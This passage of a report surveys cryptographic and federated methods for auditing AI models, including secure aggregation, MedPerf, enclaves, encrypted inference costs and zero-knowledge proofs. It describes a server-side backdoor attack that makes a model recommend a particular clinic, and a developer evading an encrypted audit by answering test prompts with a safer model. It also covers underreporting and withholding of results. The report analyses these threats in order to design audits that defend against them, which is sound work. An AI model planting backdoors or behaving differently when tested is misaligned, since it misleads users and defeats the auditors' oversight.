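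The server must be able to recover masks even from a participant that has vanished. So before sending their numbers, all participants split their secrets into shares and give one to each of the others, encrypted so that the server can't read them. They use a method called Shamir secret sharing. To split its self-mask of 45 so that any two of three shares can restore it, C picks a random slope, say 7, and draws a line that starts at a height of 45. The heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 52, 59 and 66, and these are the shares. Anyone with the first two can see that the line rises by 7 per step and trace it back to 45. A single share fits every possible starting height. (The real method works modulo a large prime, and uses curves if it takes more than two shares to restore the secret.)

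C splits the key behind its pairwise masks in the same way. If the server reports that C dropped out, the others send their shares of that key. If C's number arrived, they send their shares of its self-mask instead. An honest participant never releases both kinds of share for the same developer, so that one of C's two layers of masking stays in place. But a dishonest server could collect both kinds by telling A that C had dropped out and telling B that it had not. To prevent this, one version of the protocol has participants sign the list of those still present and compare signatures before they send any shares.

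Bonawitz and colleagues tested the simpler version with 1,000 participants who each submitted 100,000 numbers. The server needed about 5 seconds of computing when everyone stayed and nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that participants could drop out on purpose to slow the system down. These delays would not matter for a few developers submitting a few counts each.

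MELLODDY made two changes. It left out the secret shares, because all ten companies had to stay connected throughout. It also gave the companies an additional shared mask that the server did not have, so the server added up the updates without being able to read even the total. A regulator collecting incident counts would not want the second change, because it needs the total.

### Why small groups are a problem

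Like the hospitals in the introduction, A and B could collude, subtract their 13 incidents from the total of 15 and learn that C had 2. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because C's count follows from the total itself. In general, if k of n participants collude, they learn the sum for the remaining n − k. Nine of MELLODDY's ten companies would have had to collude to expose the tenth, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so fewer would need to collude to expose one of them.

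A can do the subtraction without colluding with B if B publishes its 9 incidents in a safety report. A total of zero, whether overall or in one category of incident, would reveal every developer's count. Breaking the totals down into many categories would make a zero more likely.

The server may collude as well. To handle both dropouts and collusion, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend settings that remain secure if fewer than a third of the participants collude with the server. That tolerates three colluders among ten drug companies but none among three developers. Three developers could instead require everyone to stay until the end, as MELLODDY did. A and the server together would then learn only that B and C had 11 incidents in total.

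Changes in membership create another leak. If A and B publish a total of 13, and the total for the same year becomes 15 after C joins, everyone can work out that C's count is 2. MELLODDY faced a similar problem with molecules. If a company left and the signs of a certain compound disappeared from the combined update, the compound had probably belonged to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest legally requiring companies to join or leave only in groups.

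Some information leaks even if no participant colludes or drops out. A participant can run a membership test on the combined update and learn that one of the companies used a certain molecule, though not which company. The MELLODDY partners accepted this remaining risk. With ten companies, the test reveals little about any one of a participant's nine rivals, but with three developers there would be only two possible sources.

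### Servers and participants that cheat

The stronger version of the protocol keeps inputs secret from a dishonest server, but it does not ensure that the server reports the correct total. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* that such a server could ignore some participants in federated training, bias the model, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

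In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind on models that answer medical and legal questions. Their server reconstructed some of the participants' training text from the updates, then used it to retrain the finished model so that, for example, it recommended a particular clinic when a user asked for one. The backdoor worked almost every time and barely affected other answers. Secure aggregation would have made the attack harder, because the server relied on seeing individual updates. But the server would still have controlled the model it handed out, and could also have tampered with the model before training, as in the attack by Gong and colleagues.

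Bottoni and colleagues propose a way to detect when a server gives a wrong sum. Each participant signs its own numbers with a special kind of signature, and the server can combine these signatures into one that is valid only for the true sum. If the server reported 10 incidents instead of 15, the developers would see that the combined signature did not match that total. The method needs a trusted party to set it up, and it shows only that the server correctly added the numbers it received.

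False contributions are a harder problem, because the protocol hides the numbers that someone would need to check. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that a participant could double its real values without anyone noticing. They considered requiring each participant to prove that its numbers lay within an agreed range, but in 2017 one such proof would have taken more resources than the rest of the protocol. In *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) used zero-knowledge proofs against a narrower form of cheating, in which participants lie to gain more weight in the average. Their method took only 1.2 times the computing time and 1.3 times the traffic of existing methods.

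MELLODDY used no such proofs and assumed that its companies were semi-honest. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that the companies had no real incentive to corrupt the training, since a company that manipulated its data could damage its own model more than its rivals'. The cryptographic protection also depended on conventional oversight of the software that ran it. An outside security firm audited the platform, all the companies approved it, and at least three of them had to review every later change to the code.

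### Proving that everyone followed the rules

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, October 2026) presents a framework that replaces some of that trust with proofs. It addresses the problem that the server can't see the participants' data and they can't see how it combines their updates. The members of the federation agree on rules before training starts. Each participant then commits to its data and sends a zero-knowledge proof that its contribution follows the rules, for instance that its new model reaches a required level of quality on those data. The server proves that it used every recorded contribution exactly once and with the agreed weight. An auditor can later repeat all these checks from the public messages, without seeing any private data.

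Proofs of this kind can require a lot of computation, since proving an entire training run means proving every step of it. George and colleagues reduce this by having participants prove only the agreed conditions, so a simple rule takes less computation to check than a demanding one. Checking an incident count would be simple compared with checking a model.

Their guarantees have gaps that matter for oversight. They admit that a proof "does not show that this data is genuine or representative". The server's proof covers only the contributions the server recorded, so the server could leave one out before the record was complete, unless participants submitted their contributions to a public log that nobody could alter. The security analysis also assumes that dishonest participants do not collude with the server. The proofs do not hide a participant's contribution from the server, and hiding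 it requires an additional method such as encryption.

The framework could require each developer to commit to every entry in its incident log on the day it was made. At the end of the year, the developer would prove that its reported count of serious incidents matched the number of entries marked as serious. It could then no longer delete an embarrassing entry before reporting the count. But the proof would still be valid if staff had never logged a serious incident or had marked it as minor.

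### Pooled counts as a tool of oversight

A total across developers could still show whether serious incidents were becoming more common in the industry, and B could see that its 9 incidents were well above the average of 5. Developers might also agree to report more if their individual counts could not reach the press or competitors. However, an outside audit usually has to establish whether a particular model or developer is safe, which a total cannot show.

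The incentives to be honest are also weaker than in MELLODDY, where a drug company that corrupted the shared model would have had to use that model itself. A developer that lies about its incidents loses nothing. If A reports 0 incidents instead of 4, the total is 11, and A still learns that B and C had 11 incidents between them. B and C, who reported honestly, believe that the industry is safer than it is.

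Whether to hide the counts depends on who collects them. Withanage and colleagues point out that in police work, the body that combines the updates may already have a legal right to the underlying information, so hiding individual contributions from it may serve little purpose. The same applies to a regulator entitled to each developer's incident reports. It could publish only the total and still inspect B's logs to find out why there were 9 incidents, or A's to find out why there were none. A list of incident counts is also much less dangerous for a third party to hold than weights and prompts. Secure aggregation is more useful where the developers accept no common authority, for example because they work in countries that distrust each other's regulators, although nobody could inspect all of their logs in that case either.

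Pooling suits evaluators better than developers. Suppose three evaluators test the same model on 150, 400 and 450 secret prompts and find 3, 12 and 5 dangerous answers. Through secure aggregation, they could publish the total of 20 dangerous answers out of 1,000, or 2%, without revealing that the second evaluator's prompts produced the most. The developer would learn less about what to train against, and the larger sample would give a more reliable estimate than any one test. Evaluators also have less reason than developers to underreport failures.

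The evaluators would need a common definition of a dangerous answer, and they would have to avoid publishing their separate results elsewhere. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If all 5 of the third evaluator's failures concerned the same pathogen, the public would want to know that, but the 2% figure would not reveal it. Pooling also does not protect the prompts, because it starts only after the model has answered them.

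## MedPerf and the testing of medical models on data that stay in hospital

MedPerf is a free platform for testing medical AI models at many hospitals without collecting the patients' data in one place. It uses federated evaluation, which means it sends finished models to the hospitals and collects only the models' scores. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also runs standard speed tests for AI hardware, launched MedPerf in 2023.

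Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, say that scores reveal orders of magnitude less about patients than model updates do. They also say that a hospital's computer needs no network connection while the test runs, which makes it easier to check exactly what leaves the hospital.

### How a hospital runs a test

A benchmark committee first defines the test. Its members may be regulators, doctors, patient groups or owners of models and data. They choose the medical task and decide which patients qualify, how experts should label the scans and how to calculate the score. They also decide which hospitals and models may take part.

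MedPerf distributes its software in three containers, each of which bundles a program with everything it needs to run the same way on different computers. The first converts the hospital's scans to a common format and checks for corrupted files, the second contains the model and makes predictions, and the third compares those predictions with the experts' labels and writes the scores to a file.

MedPerf's central server keeps a register of containers, datasets and results, but does not store models or patient data. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) describes the original design, in which owners register a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) of each model and dataset. The design also cuts new code off from the network and from most of the hospital's files, so that a malicious model cannot send scans out.

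*Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, a set of instructions from the brain tumour research group RANO for hospitals in a current study, describes the work involved. Hospital staff first allow MedPerf to register the dataset's hash and some summary statistics. For 50 patients, each scanned at two points in time, a compatibility test then takes about 10 hours, and the study's remaining models run one after another for about 33 more. Finally, someone at the hospital submits each model's results separately, and MedPerf uploads them only after that person confirms.

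### What testing at 32 institutions revealed

Karargyris and colleagues first tried MedPerf in small pilots, in which models outlined brain tumours and the pancreas and recognised the stages of an operation from video. The brain and pancreas pilots used public datasets, each standing in for a hospital, so they tested the software with no private data to protect. The surgical pilot used private videos. Users complained about sparse documentation and poor error messages.

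The largest test was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition run by the tumour initiative and its partners. Zenk, Baid and colleagues describe it in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The challenge tested 41 models on data from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the models were new entries, and 36 came from an earlier competition. Five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical problems, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

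The best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with the roughly 0.83 that experts typically reach when their outlines of the same tumour are compared with one another. The leading models scored about the same at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. Even the best model failed badly in some cases, marking signs of other diseases as tumour and missing small growths separate from the main one. Such failures also occurred at institutions that had contributed other patients to the training data.

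Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, gives a starker example from the tumour work, in which a model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. Mitchell does not name the model or the institutions, or define accuracy, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, a developer who tested only at the first institution would have thought the model nearly ready for use.

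An overall average could have hidden the problem too. If the first institution had 900 scans and the second had 100, accuracy across all scans would be (900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.63) / 1,000 = 91.8%. Weighting the two institutions equally would give 79%. The challenge organisers ranked the models at each institution separately and gave every institution the same weight, so that large ones would not dominate the ranking.

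The experts' labels were also a problem. After the challenge, an organiser looked through the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 of them (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, and some scans were duplicates. Removing these cases did not significantly change the results. But the organiser could check the labels only because those institutions were able to share the data afterwards.

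Where a hospital cannot share its scans, low scores can indicate labelling errors, as they did at Site 48. More than half of the labelling errors were in the fifth of cases on which a leading model scored worst. However, a low score alone does not show whether the model or the expert was wrong. Many hospitals had also produced their outlines by correcting those of three existing models, which may have favoured similar models in the test. MLCommons has considered letting a central pool of experts label scans remotely, because experience varies so much between hospitals.

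Coordination was a bigger obstacle than computing time. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics card, but setting up the software across the institutions took several weeks of emails, shared log files and video calls. Setup seems to have become easier since then. MLCommons reports that in a more recent study, seven sites tested a model on 1,568 scans through a new browser interface, and the lead investigator saw no significant support delays. However, that study was much smaller and evaluated only one model.

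### What the plain version leaves to trust

MedPerf's ordinary version protects patients' data but gives the hospital the model. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a separate risk, and in 2023 they listed model protection as still in development. A container does not hide its contents from the computer that runs it. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* lists several ways to steal a model run on someone else's computer, such as copying it from memory or from saved files. A contract can forbid copying, but the developer may never find out that someone broke it. The risk was acceptable in the tumour challenge because researchers had already published descriptions of most of the models.

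MedPerf's developers also planned for models that a company offers only through an API, such as GPT-4. The container would then hold a small program that sends the hospital's data to the company's service. This keeps the weights secret, but the patients' data leave the hospital, and their protection depends on the company's compliance with health privacy law.

The organiser has to trust the scores that the hospital reports. The registered hashes identify the model and dataset the hospital should use, but they do not prove that a score came from them. If a model got 63 of 100 scans right, a dishonest hospital could report 95, and the file would look normal to the organiser. The step that protects its patients also lets the hospital withhold a result it dislikes. Most hospitals have little reason to cheat, but MedPerf allows one organisation to own both the data and a model in the same test,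 which would give it a reason to.

### Moving the test into an enclave

MLCommons had worked on these weaknesses before, in a prototype with Intel and Notre Dame. The hospital placed its dataset in an enclave along with a digital contract that set out the permitted uses. The enclave enforced the contract automatically, so the hospital no longer had to run every requested test itself.

In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that brings the model and the patient data together inside an enclave on Google's machines. According to Mitchell, the hospitals, the other participants and Google cannot see the data or the model's code during the test. The enclave covers an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics card, and it receives patient data only after attestation confirms that it is running the approved software. The tumour initiative already uses this version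 with private MRI scans.

The developer no longer has to give hospitals a readable copy of its model. If the scoring program also runs inside the enclave, the organiser has evidence that the score came from the agreed software, which a hospital's own report cannot provide. However, the patients' data now travel, encrypted, to a cloud company's computer. Hospitals that joined on the understanding that data would stay in hospital may need to seek approval again. Everyone also has to trust the chip makers.

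An enclave does not detect or correct bad data. It would have processed the empty outlines and duplicate scans from the tumour challenge in the same way as correct ones. A hospital could also leave out its most difficult cases before registering the dataset, and both the hash and the attestation would still be valid.

### In a frontier audit, the test has to travel

MedPerf sends the model to the data because the model is small and privacy law restricts what hospitals may do with scans. In a frontier audit, the test is small and the developer guards the weights.

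Rough estimates show how large the difference is. A brain scan at one-cubic-millimetre resolution has about 9 million points. At two bytes per point, four scans for each of the challenge's 2,625 patients take up about 190 gigabytes before compression. A tumour model with 30 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up about 0.1 gigabytes. For the frontier audit, the estimate assumes 1,000 prompts of 1,000 characters each and a model with a trillion weights at one byte each.

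| | Test material | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour challenge | 190 GB | 0.1 GB | The test is over 1,000 times larger |
| Frontier audit | 0.001 GB | 1,000 GB | The model is a million times larger |

Even much smaller language models are awkward to move. SCC's *MLPerf rules and validation* advises teams in a student computing contest to download their models before arriving, because the files for a model with 70 billion weights can take up to 500 gigabytes.

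The weights could still be sent elsewhere despite their size. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer 1,000 gigabytes in a little over two hours. Running the model is harder, since the weights alone would need 13 H100 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But the main obstacle is that the developer does not want anyone else to have a copy.

So the prompts have to go to the model, as they do in an ordinary test through an API. This creates the same weaknesses as plain MedPerf with the roles reversed, because the developer, like the hospital in MedPerf, holds the other side's confidential material (here, the auditor's prompts) and controls the result. The risk is greater than in the medical version because a hospital gains little from copying a tumour model or inflating its score, whereas a frontier developer has a direct interest in both the prompts and the result.

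The enclave version of MedPerf is therefore the one that carries over to audits of frontier models. Neither the hospital's nor the developer's ordinary computers need access to both the patient data and the model, and it matters less which of the two travels further. MLCommons and Google applied the same idea to a Gemini model in August 2026, with some of the same people involved. Medical models fit on one graphics card, but the enclave for a trillion-weight model would have to span many.

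### What audits can borrow from MedPerf

Much of MedPerf's procedure is useful whether the developer's model goes to the auditor or the auditor's secret prompts go to the developer. A committee for a biological weapons audit could agree in advance which version of the model to test, whether its safety filters are on, how many attempts each prompt gets and which answers count as dangerous help. Neither side could then change the rules after an unwelcome score. MedPerf lets model owners sit on its committees, which would be reasonable in an audit for setting these rules but not for choosing secret prompts.

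MedPerf also supplies public or synthetic sample data so that developers can get their software working before it runs on real patients' scans. An evaluator could likewise provide harmless prompts in the same format as the secret ones, and Trask and colleagues have the developer supply a mock version of its model. Finding faults early matters more in an audit than in a hospital. When software failed during the tumour challenge, the organisers asked for the log files, but in an audit these might contain a secret prompt or details of the model's architecture. Some faults will appear only with the real material, as they did at the hospitals, so the two sides should also agree beforehand on what an error message may reveal.

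The approval steps need more adaptation. Both sides can reasonably approve the software before it runs, and each can check that the output contains nothing it did not agree to release. But MedPerf also lets the hospital withhold a score and, if the committee allows it, lets the model's owner decide whether others may see the result. A frontier developer with that right could publish its good scores and withhold the rest. In an audit, the parties should approve the form of the output before the test, for example one percentage per category, and agree that neither can block the result after seeing it.

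An audit usually has no sites, but its results can vary by evaluator, subject or language, and it could report them separately in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 63% in Malay. The lowest score matters most because an attacker can choose the language, whereas patients rarely choose their hospital by how well its AI works. However, a detailed breakdown would lose the protection that SecureBio gets from releasing only overall figures. A reasonable compromise would be to publish results for a few broad categories, each with enough prompts that its score reveals little about any single prompt.

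## Encrypted testing of a chest X-ray model, and the cost for a language model

MedPerf's ordinary version gives the hospital a copy of the model, and its enclave version requires everyone to trust the chip makers. Secure two-party computation avoids both problems by using cryptography alone to hide the vendor's weights from the hospital and the hospital's images from the vendor. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, 2021) tests this method on a model that reads chest X-rays.

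### Testing 1,149 X-rays

The model was a DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers and 7 million weights. It came from CheXpert, a public competition for reading chest X-rays, and estimates the probability of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Soin and colleagues tested it on 668 images from the competition's private test set and 481 from six other hospitals and imaging centres. The images came from seven sites in the United States and India, and panels of radiologists had labelled every one.

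The software, an open-source compiler called CrypTFlow2, takes a model's architecture without its weights and produces two programs. The vendor's program reads the weights and the hospital's program reads an image. The programs then exchange scrambled numbers until the hospital obtains the prediction. Soin and colleagues checked that the hospital's program contained no weights.

They used the same ranking score as the BloodCounts! simulation. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Seven of the nine scores they reported across the two test sets were the same to two decimal places with and without encryption. With encryption, the score for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) rose from 0.81 to 0.82, and the score for an enlarged heart from 0.88 to 0.90. Encryption cannot make a model better at reading X-rays, so the second difference must be some kind of small error.

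Soin and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the model's outputs and concluded that encryption had not changed their distribution. That conclusion is a little too strong, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. The test also compared the overall spread of the outputs, but comparing the two outputs for each image would have been more convincing.

Each encrypted prediction took 15 minutes, compared with about 0.3 seconds without encryption. The two machines exchanged 60 gigabytes to process one 0.3-megabyte image. At that rate, processing all 1,149 images one after another would take 12 days and generate 69 terabytes of traffic. Using more machines in parallel would reduce the time but not the traffic.

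The machines were ordinary, with four processor cores each, but they had a very fast connection of 3 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, moving 60 gigabytes would take 80 minutes. A real vendor and hospital would probably have to rent machines close to each other.

Soin and colleagues argue that encrypted testing could still save time, because the legal agreements for an ordinary test can take weeks or months. This is plausible, but their study could not show it. The "vendor" and the "hospital" were two virtual machines, and the model was a competition entry, so there were no commercial secrets to negotiate over. A real hospital's lawyers might also want to review a protocol that sends out patient data, even if the data is encrypted.

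### Multiplying numbers that neither side can see

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The two drug firms in the introduction added their secret numbers by splitting them into random shares and adding the shares separately. Multiplying secret numbers is harder because the vendor's share of the weight must also be multiplied by the hospital's share of the pixel, and neither side may show the other its share.

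A common solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The vendor and the hospital each receive a share of all three in advance, but neither learns the numbers themselves. Suppose the vendor's weight w is 7 and the hospital's pixel x is 6:

| | True value | Vendor's share | Hospital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Pixel x | 6 | −2 | 8 |
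| Random number a | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Random number b | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Product c = a × b | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| w − a, which both sides see | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x − b, which both sides see | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Result w × x | 42 | 57 | −15 |

Both sides subtract their share of a from their share of w, and their share of b from their share of x. They exchange the results and learn that w − a = 3 and x − b = 5. The 3 does not tell the hospital the weight, because the hospital does not know a, and the 5 does not tell the vendor the pixel, because the vendor does not know b. (As in secure aggregation, real systems work modulo a large number.) Since w = a + 3 and x = b + 5,

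w × x = (a + 3)(b + 5) = c + 5a + 3b + 15.

Each side can work out its share of this from the shares it already holds, as long as only one of them adds the 15. The vendor gets 6 + 45 − 9 + 15 = 57, and the hospital gets −2 − 25 + 12 = −15. The two results sum to 42, which is 7 × 6, but neither side has seen that total.

Each triple can be used only once. If the vendor also used a = 4 to hide a weight of 9, the hospital would see a 3 and then a 5, and would learn that the second weight was larger by 2. A large model therefore needs an enormous number of triples. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes that a dealer prepares this random material for two servers that do not collude. Soin and colleagues wanted to avoid a third party, which might need its own legal agreements, so they illustrate multiplication with homomorphic encryption, which needs no dealer.

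Between its rounds of multiplication, a network applies non-linear functions, which add the most overhead. A common one keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It should leave 42 unchanged, but the vendor sees only 57 and the hospital sees only −15, so neither knows whether the total is positive. To find out without revealing the total, they must run a longer protocol that compares their shares, once for every number in the layer. Ma and colleagues report that graphics cards now handle the multiplications quickly, and that non-linear functions and rounding account for most of the remaining overhead.

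Language models use more complicated functions, including exponentials and division. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) simplified one called GeLU, which is almost zero for inputs below −4 and almost equal to the input above 3. Between −4 and 3, they replaced it with two polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. The computers still have to select the right formula for each number without learning which one they selected.

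### What this kind of test takes for granted

CrypTFlow2 assumes that both sides are semi-honest. It protects the vendor's weights and the hospital's images if both run the agreed programs. It does not check where the weights came from, so a vendor could enter the weights of a better model than the one it sells.

This matters more in a frontier audit because ordinary users do not send encrypted prompts. The developer would know that every encrypted prompt was part of a test, and could answer them all with a safer model without reading them. An encrypted audit therefore also needs a proof that the developer used the model being audited.

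The hospital also learns the model's architecture, since the compiler builds both programs from it. DenseNet-121 is a published design, so the "vendor" lost nothing by revealing it, but frontier developers treat their architectures as secrets.

Even with these assumptions, an encrypted audit would have one advantage over a test through an ordinary API. Only the evaluator would see the answers, so the developer could not use them to work out the questions or to train the model for the test.

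### Encrypted statistics from many hospitals

Many medical studies need only counts and averages, which are much easier to compute on encrypted data than the output of a neural network. *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2021) used encrypted data to repeat two published studies. With ordinary homomorphic encryption, whoever holds the key can decrypt everything. The paper's method splits the key among the hospitals, so they must all cooperate to decrypt anything. A hospital's data stay secret even if all the others collude, as long as everyone follows the protocol.

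The first study compared how long 1,662 patients with advanced cancer survived on immunotherapy. A survival curve shows the percentage of patients still alive after each month. To draw one together, the hospitals only need to count how many patients each was still following each month and how many of those died. Suppose three hospitals followed 20, 30 and 50 patients, of whom 1, 2 and 2 died in the first month. The hospitals encrypt these counts and add them up to get 5 deaths among 100 patients, so the curve drops to 95%.

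The encrypted method produced exactly the same curves as the original study. It took less than 12 seconds, even with the data divided among 96 sites. Having ten times as many patients made almost no difference to the running time, because the hospitals still had the same number of monthly counts to encrypt.

The second study looked for genetic variants linked to the amount of HIV in patients' blood. It covered 1,857 patients and more than 4 million variants, and required regressions, which take many rounds of calculation. Froelicher and colleagues report that their system can complete a study of this kind with 20,000 patients in under five hours. Both studies simulated a collaboration between hospitals by dividing an existing dataset among several machines. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård,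 2026) describes a newer version of the approach, in which a committee jointly decrypts the totals.

The method is fast because each hospital does most of the computation on its own unencrypted data and encrypts only a short list of results. An audit cannot divide the computation this way because the evaluator has the prompts and the developer has the weights. Neither can do any useful part of it alone, so the entire model has to run under encryption.

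### The bill for 200,000 tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through the network. An audit with 1,000 prompts and 200-token answers therefore requires 200,000 passes.

In 2023, Dong and colleagues became the first to run a model with 7 billion weights under secure multiparty computation. It took about five minutes per token, so the audit would have taken a million minutes, or 694 days, processing one token at a time. Their system used three computers and was secure only if no two of them colluded. BumbleBee, another 2023 system, needed only two parties but took 832 seconds per token, according to *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025). At that rate, the audit would take more than five years.

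The fastest recent results for whole models use homomorphic encryption, with the evaluator holding the key. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park et al., 2026) reports 85 seconds to process a prompt and 33 seconds for each token of the answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto et al., 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token with a single graphics card, and *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) reports 5.18 minutes.

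| System | Model | Hardware | Time per token | Time for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Three computing parties | About 5 minutes | 694 days |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090 cards | 33 seconds | 77 days, including the prompts |
| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One A100 card | 1.61 minutes | 224 days |
| *ROSETTA*, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B | One A100 card | 5.18 minutes | 719 days |

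These times are rough. The ROSETTA paper describes its method as 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than Cachemir, although ROSETTA looks slower from these times. The ROSETTA team, which includes three of Cachemir's authors, measured Cachemir again and got 8.16 minutes per token, five times the original figure. Both papers estimate total time by adding up the times for separate parts of the model.

Park and colleagues encrypt only the last 128 tokens of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 characters has roughly 250 tokens, so the evaluator would have to send about half of it in readable form. The 2025 paper that gives BumbleBee's time reports a much faster 1.61 seconds per token for its own method, but for a fine-tuned model in which only a small addition is private, whereas a frontier developer has to protect the entire model.

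Non-linear functions are slow under homomorphic encryption too, and the ROSETTA paper attributes more than 70% of Cachemir's time per token to them. The usual encryption scheme can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate these functions with long chains of multiplications. Each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when that runs out the system must refresh the encrypted numbers, a slow step called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each next token under encryption, so the evaluator can go offline until the answer is finished. For Llama-3-8B, the paper projects 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token, or about ten years for the audit.

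The approximations can also change what the model writes. Cachemir's approximated model scored about the same as the original on one standard test (71.57% versus 71.32%), but *Static Bootstrap Placement* reports some steps at which the encrypted model chose a different token from the original. One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, so an evaluator should first run some harmless prompts both with and without encryption and compare the answers.

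An audit can run its prompts in parallel, however, because they are independent. With 1,000 copies of Park and colleagues' eight-card machine, all the answers would be ready in under two hours. The total work would be the same, about 15,000 hours on one card. At an assumed $1 per hour, it would cost $15,000, which a government institute could afford. The 2023 figure of 694 days therefore makes encrypted audits of a model with 7 billion weights look less feasible than they now are.

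A frontier model with a trillion weights would be 143 times larger. If the computation grows in proportion, the audit would take about 2.1 million card-hours and cost over $2 million. Even with a separate machine for each prompt, one 200-token answer would take 11 days. Frontier models also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens per prompt would multiply the cost by 50.

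The real figure could be higher or lower than this estimate. The computation for non-linear functions grows more slowly than the number of weights, which would lower it. But many large models save time by using only some of their weights for each token, and a machine that cannot read the token cannot determine which weights to skip. Memory is also a problem, since the weights of the 8-billion-weight model already take up hundreds of gigabytes once Cachemir has prepared them for encrypted computation. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests of encrypted inference stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model whose basic version has about 110 million weights. Enclaves are so much faster that *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls them the only pragmatic way to protect language models in use.

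### Questions that need only one pass

Encrypted testing takes much less computation if the model does not have to write an answer. A multiple-choice question needs only one pass through the model, after which the evaluator can see which option the model gives the highest probability. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an encrypted input of 128 tokens through Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight graphics cards. At that speed, 1,000 questions would take six hours.

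Progress has been fast. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of 366 seconds on an H100 card. Two months later, You and colleagues needed 94.5 seconds for an input of the same length on a single card of the same type. Rajore and colleagues' 2024 figure of 12.3 seconds per sample was probably also for a single pass, because the same sample took only 0.05 seconds without encryption, too little time to write a long answer.

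Fan and colleagues' system could not protect a frontier model without changes, even if it were fast enough. Before encrypting a prompt, the evaluator has to look up each token in a table that converts it into numbers, and that table is part of the model's weights. Fan and colleagues treat all the weights as public, so sharing the table is not a problem for them. A frontier developer would have to hand over the table or find a way to do the lookup under encryption.

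Multiple-choice questions also cannot replace every test. They can test whether a model can identify which laboratory method would work, but not whether it would refuse to explain the method when asked.

### Smaller jobs for cryptography

Cryptography alone is already fast enough for some other parts of an audit, such as running a small classifier. You and your colleagues ran the base version of BERT on an encrypted text in 15 seconds on one H100, so 1,000 texts would take about four hours. A misuse classifier of that size could check a developer's real conversations, which the developer may not be allowed to share, while the evaluator kept the classifier secret. Like SecureBio's reports to developers, the protocol should reveal only overall figures.

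Simple scoring functions are even faster. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026), a paper on safety audits of AI agents, reports an encrypted scoring step that took less than 0.2 seconds in 95% of trials, excluding the time to send the data over a network.

An evaluator and a developer can also compare lists without showing them to each other, for example to find out whether any secret prompts are in the training data. They convert every entry into a number, and each side raises the numbers to its own secret power. Suppose that a prompt becomes 2, the evaluator's power is 3, the developer's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after division by 23. The evaluator sends 2³ = 8, and the developer raises it to the fifth power and returns the remainder, 16. If the developer's data contain the same prompt, the developer also calculates 2⁵ = 32 and sends the remainder, 9. The evaluator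 raises 9 to the third power, also gets 16, and knows that the prompt was in the data.

With much larger numbers, the developer cannot work out the prompt from the 8, and it does not learn which prompts matched. But this method finds only exact copies, and a dishonest developer could leave entries out of its list.

Evaluators could use Froelicher and colleagues' approach to analyse their results together. Secure aggregation is enough if they only want the total number of dangerous answers. With encrypted regression, they could also test whether a model gives dangerous answers more often when prompts are longer or in certain languages, without sharing their results for individual prompts.

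## Zero-knowledge proofs of audit results

The encrypted X-ray test accepted whatever weights the vendor entered. A zero-knowledge proof can fix this by showing that the score came from weights the developer had already committed to. But the developer has to see the evaluator's prompts, because it must run the model on them to produce the proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that developers publish such proofs with their benchmark results, which customers otherwise have to take on trust.

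### Commit, ask, prove

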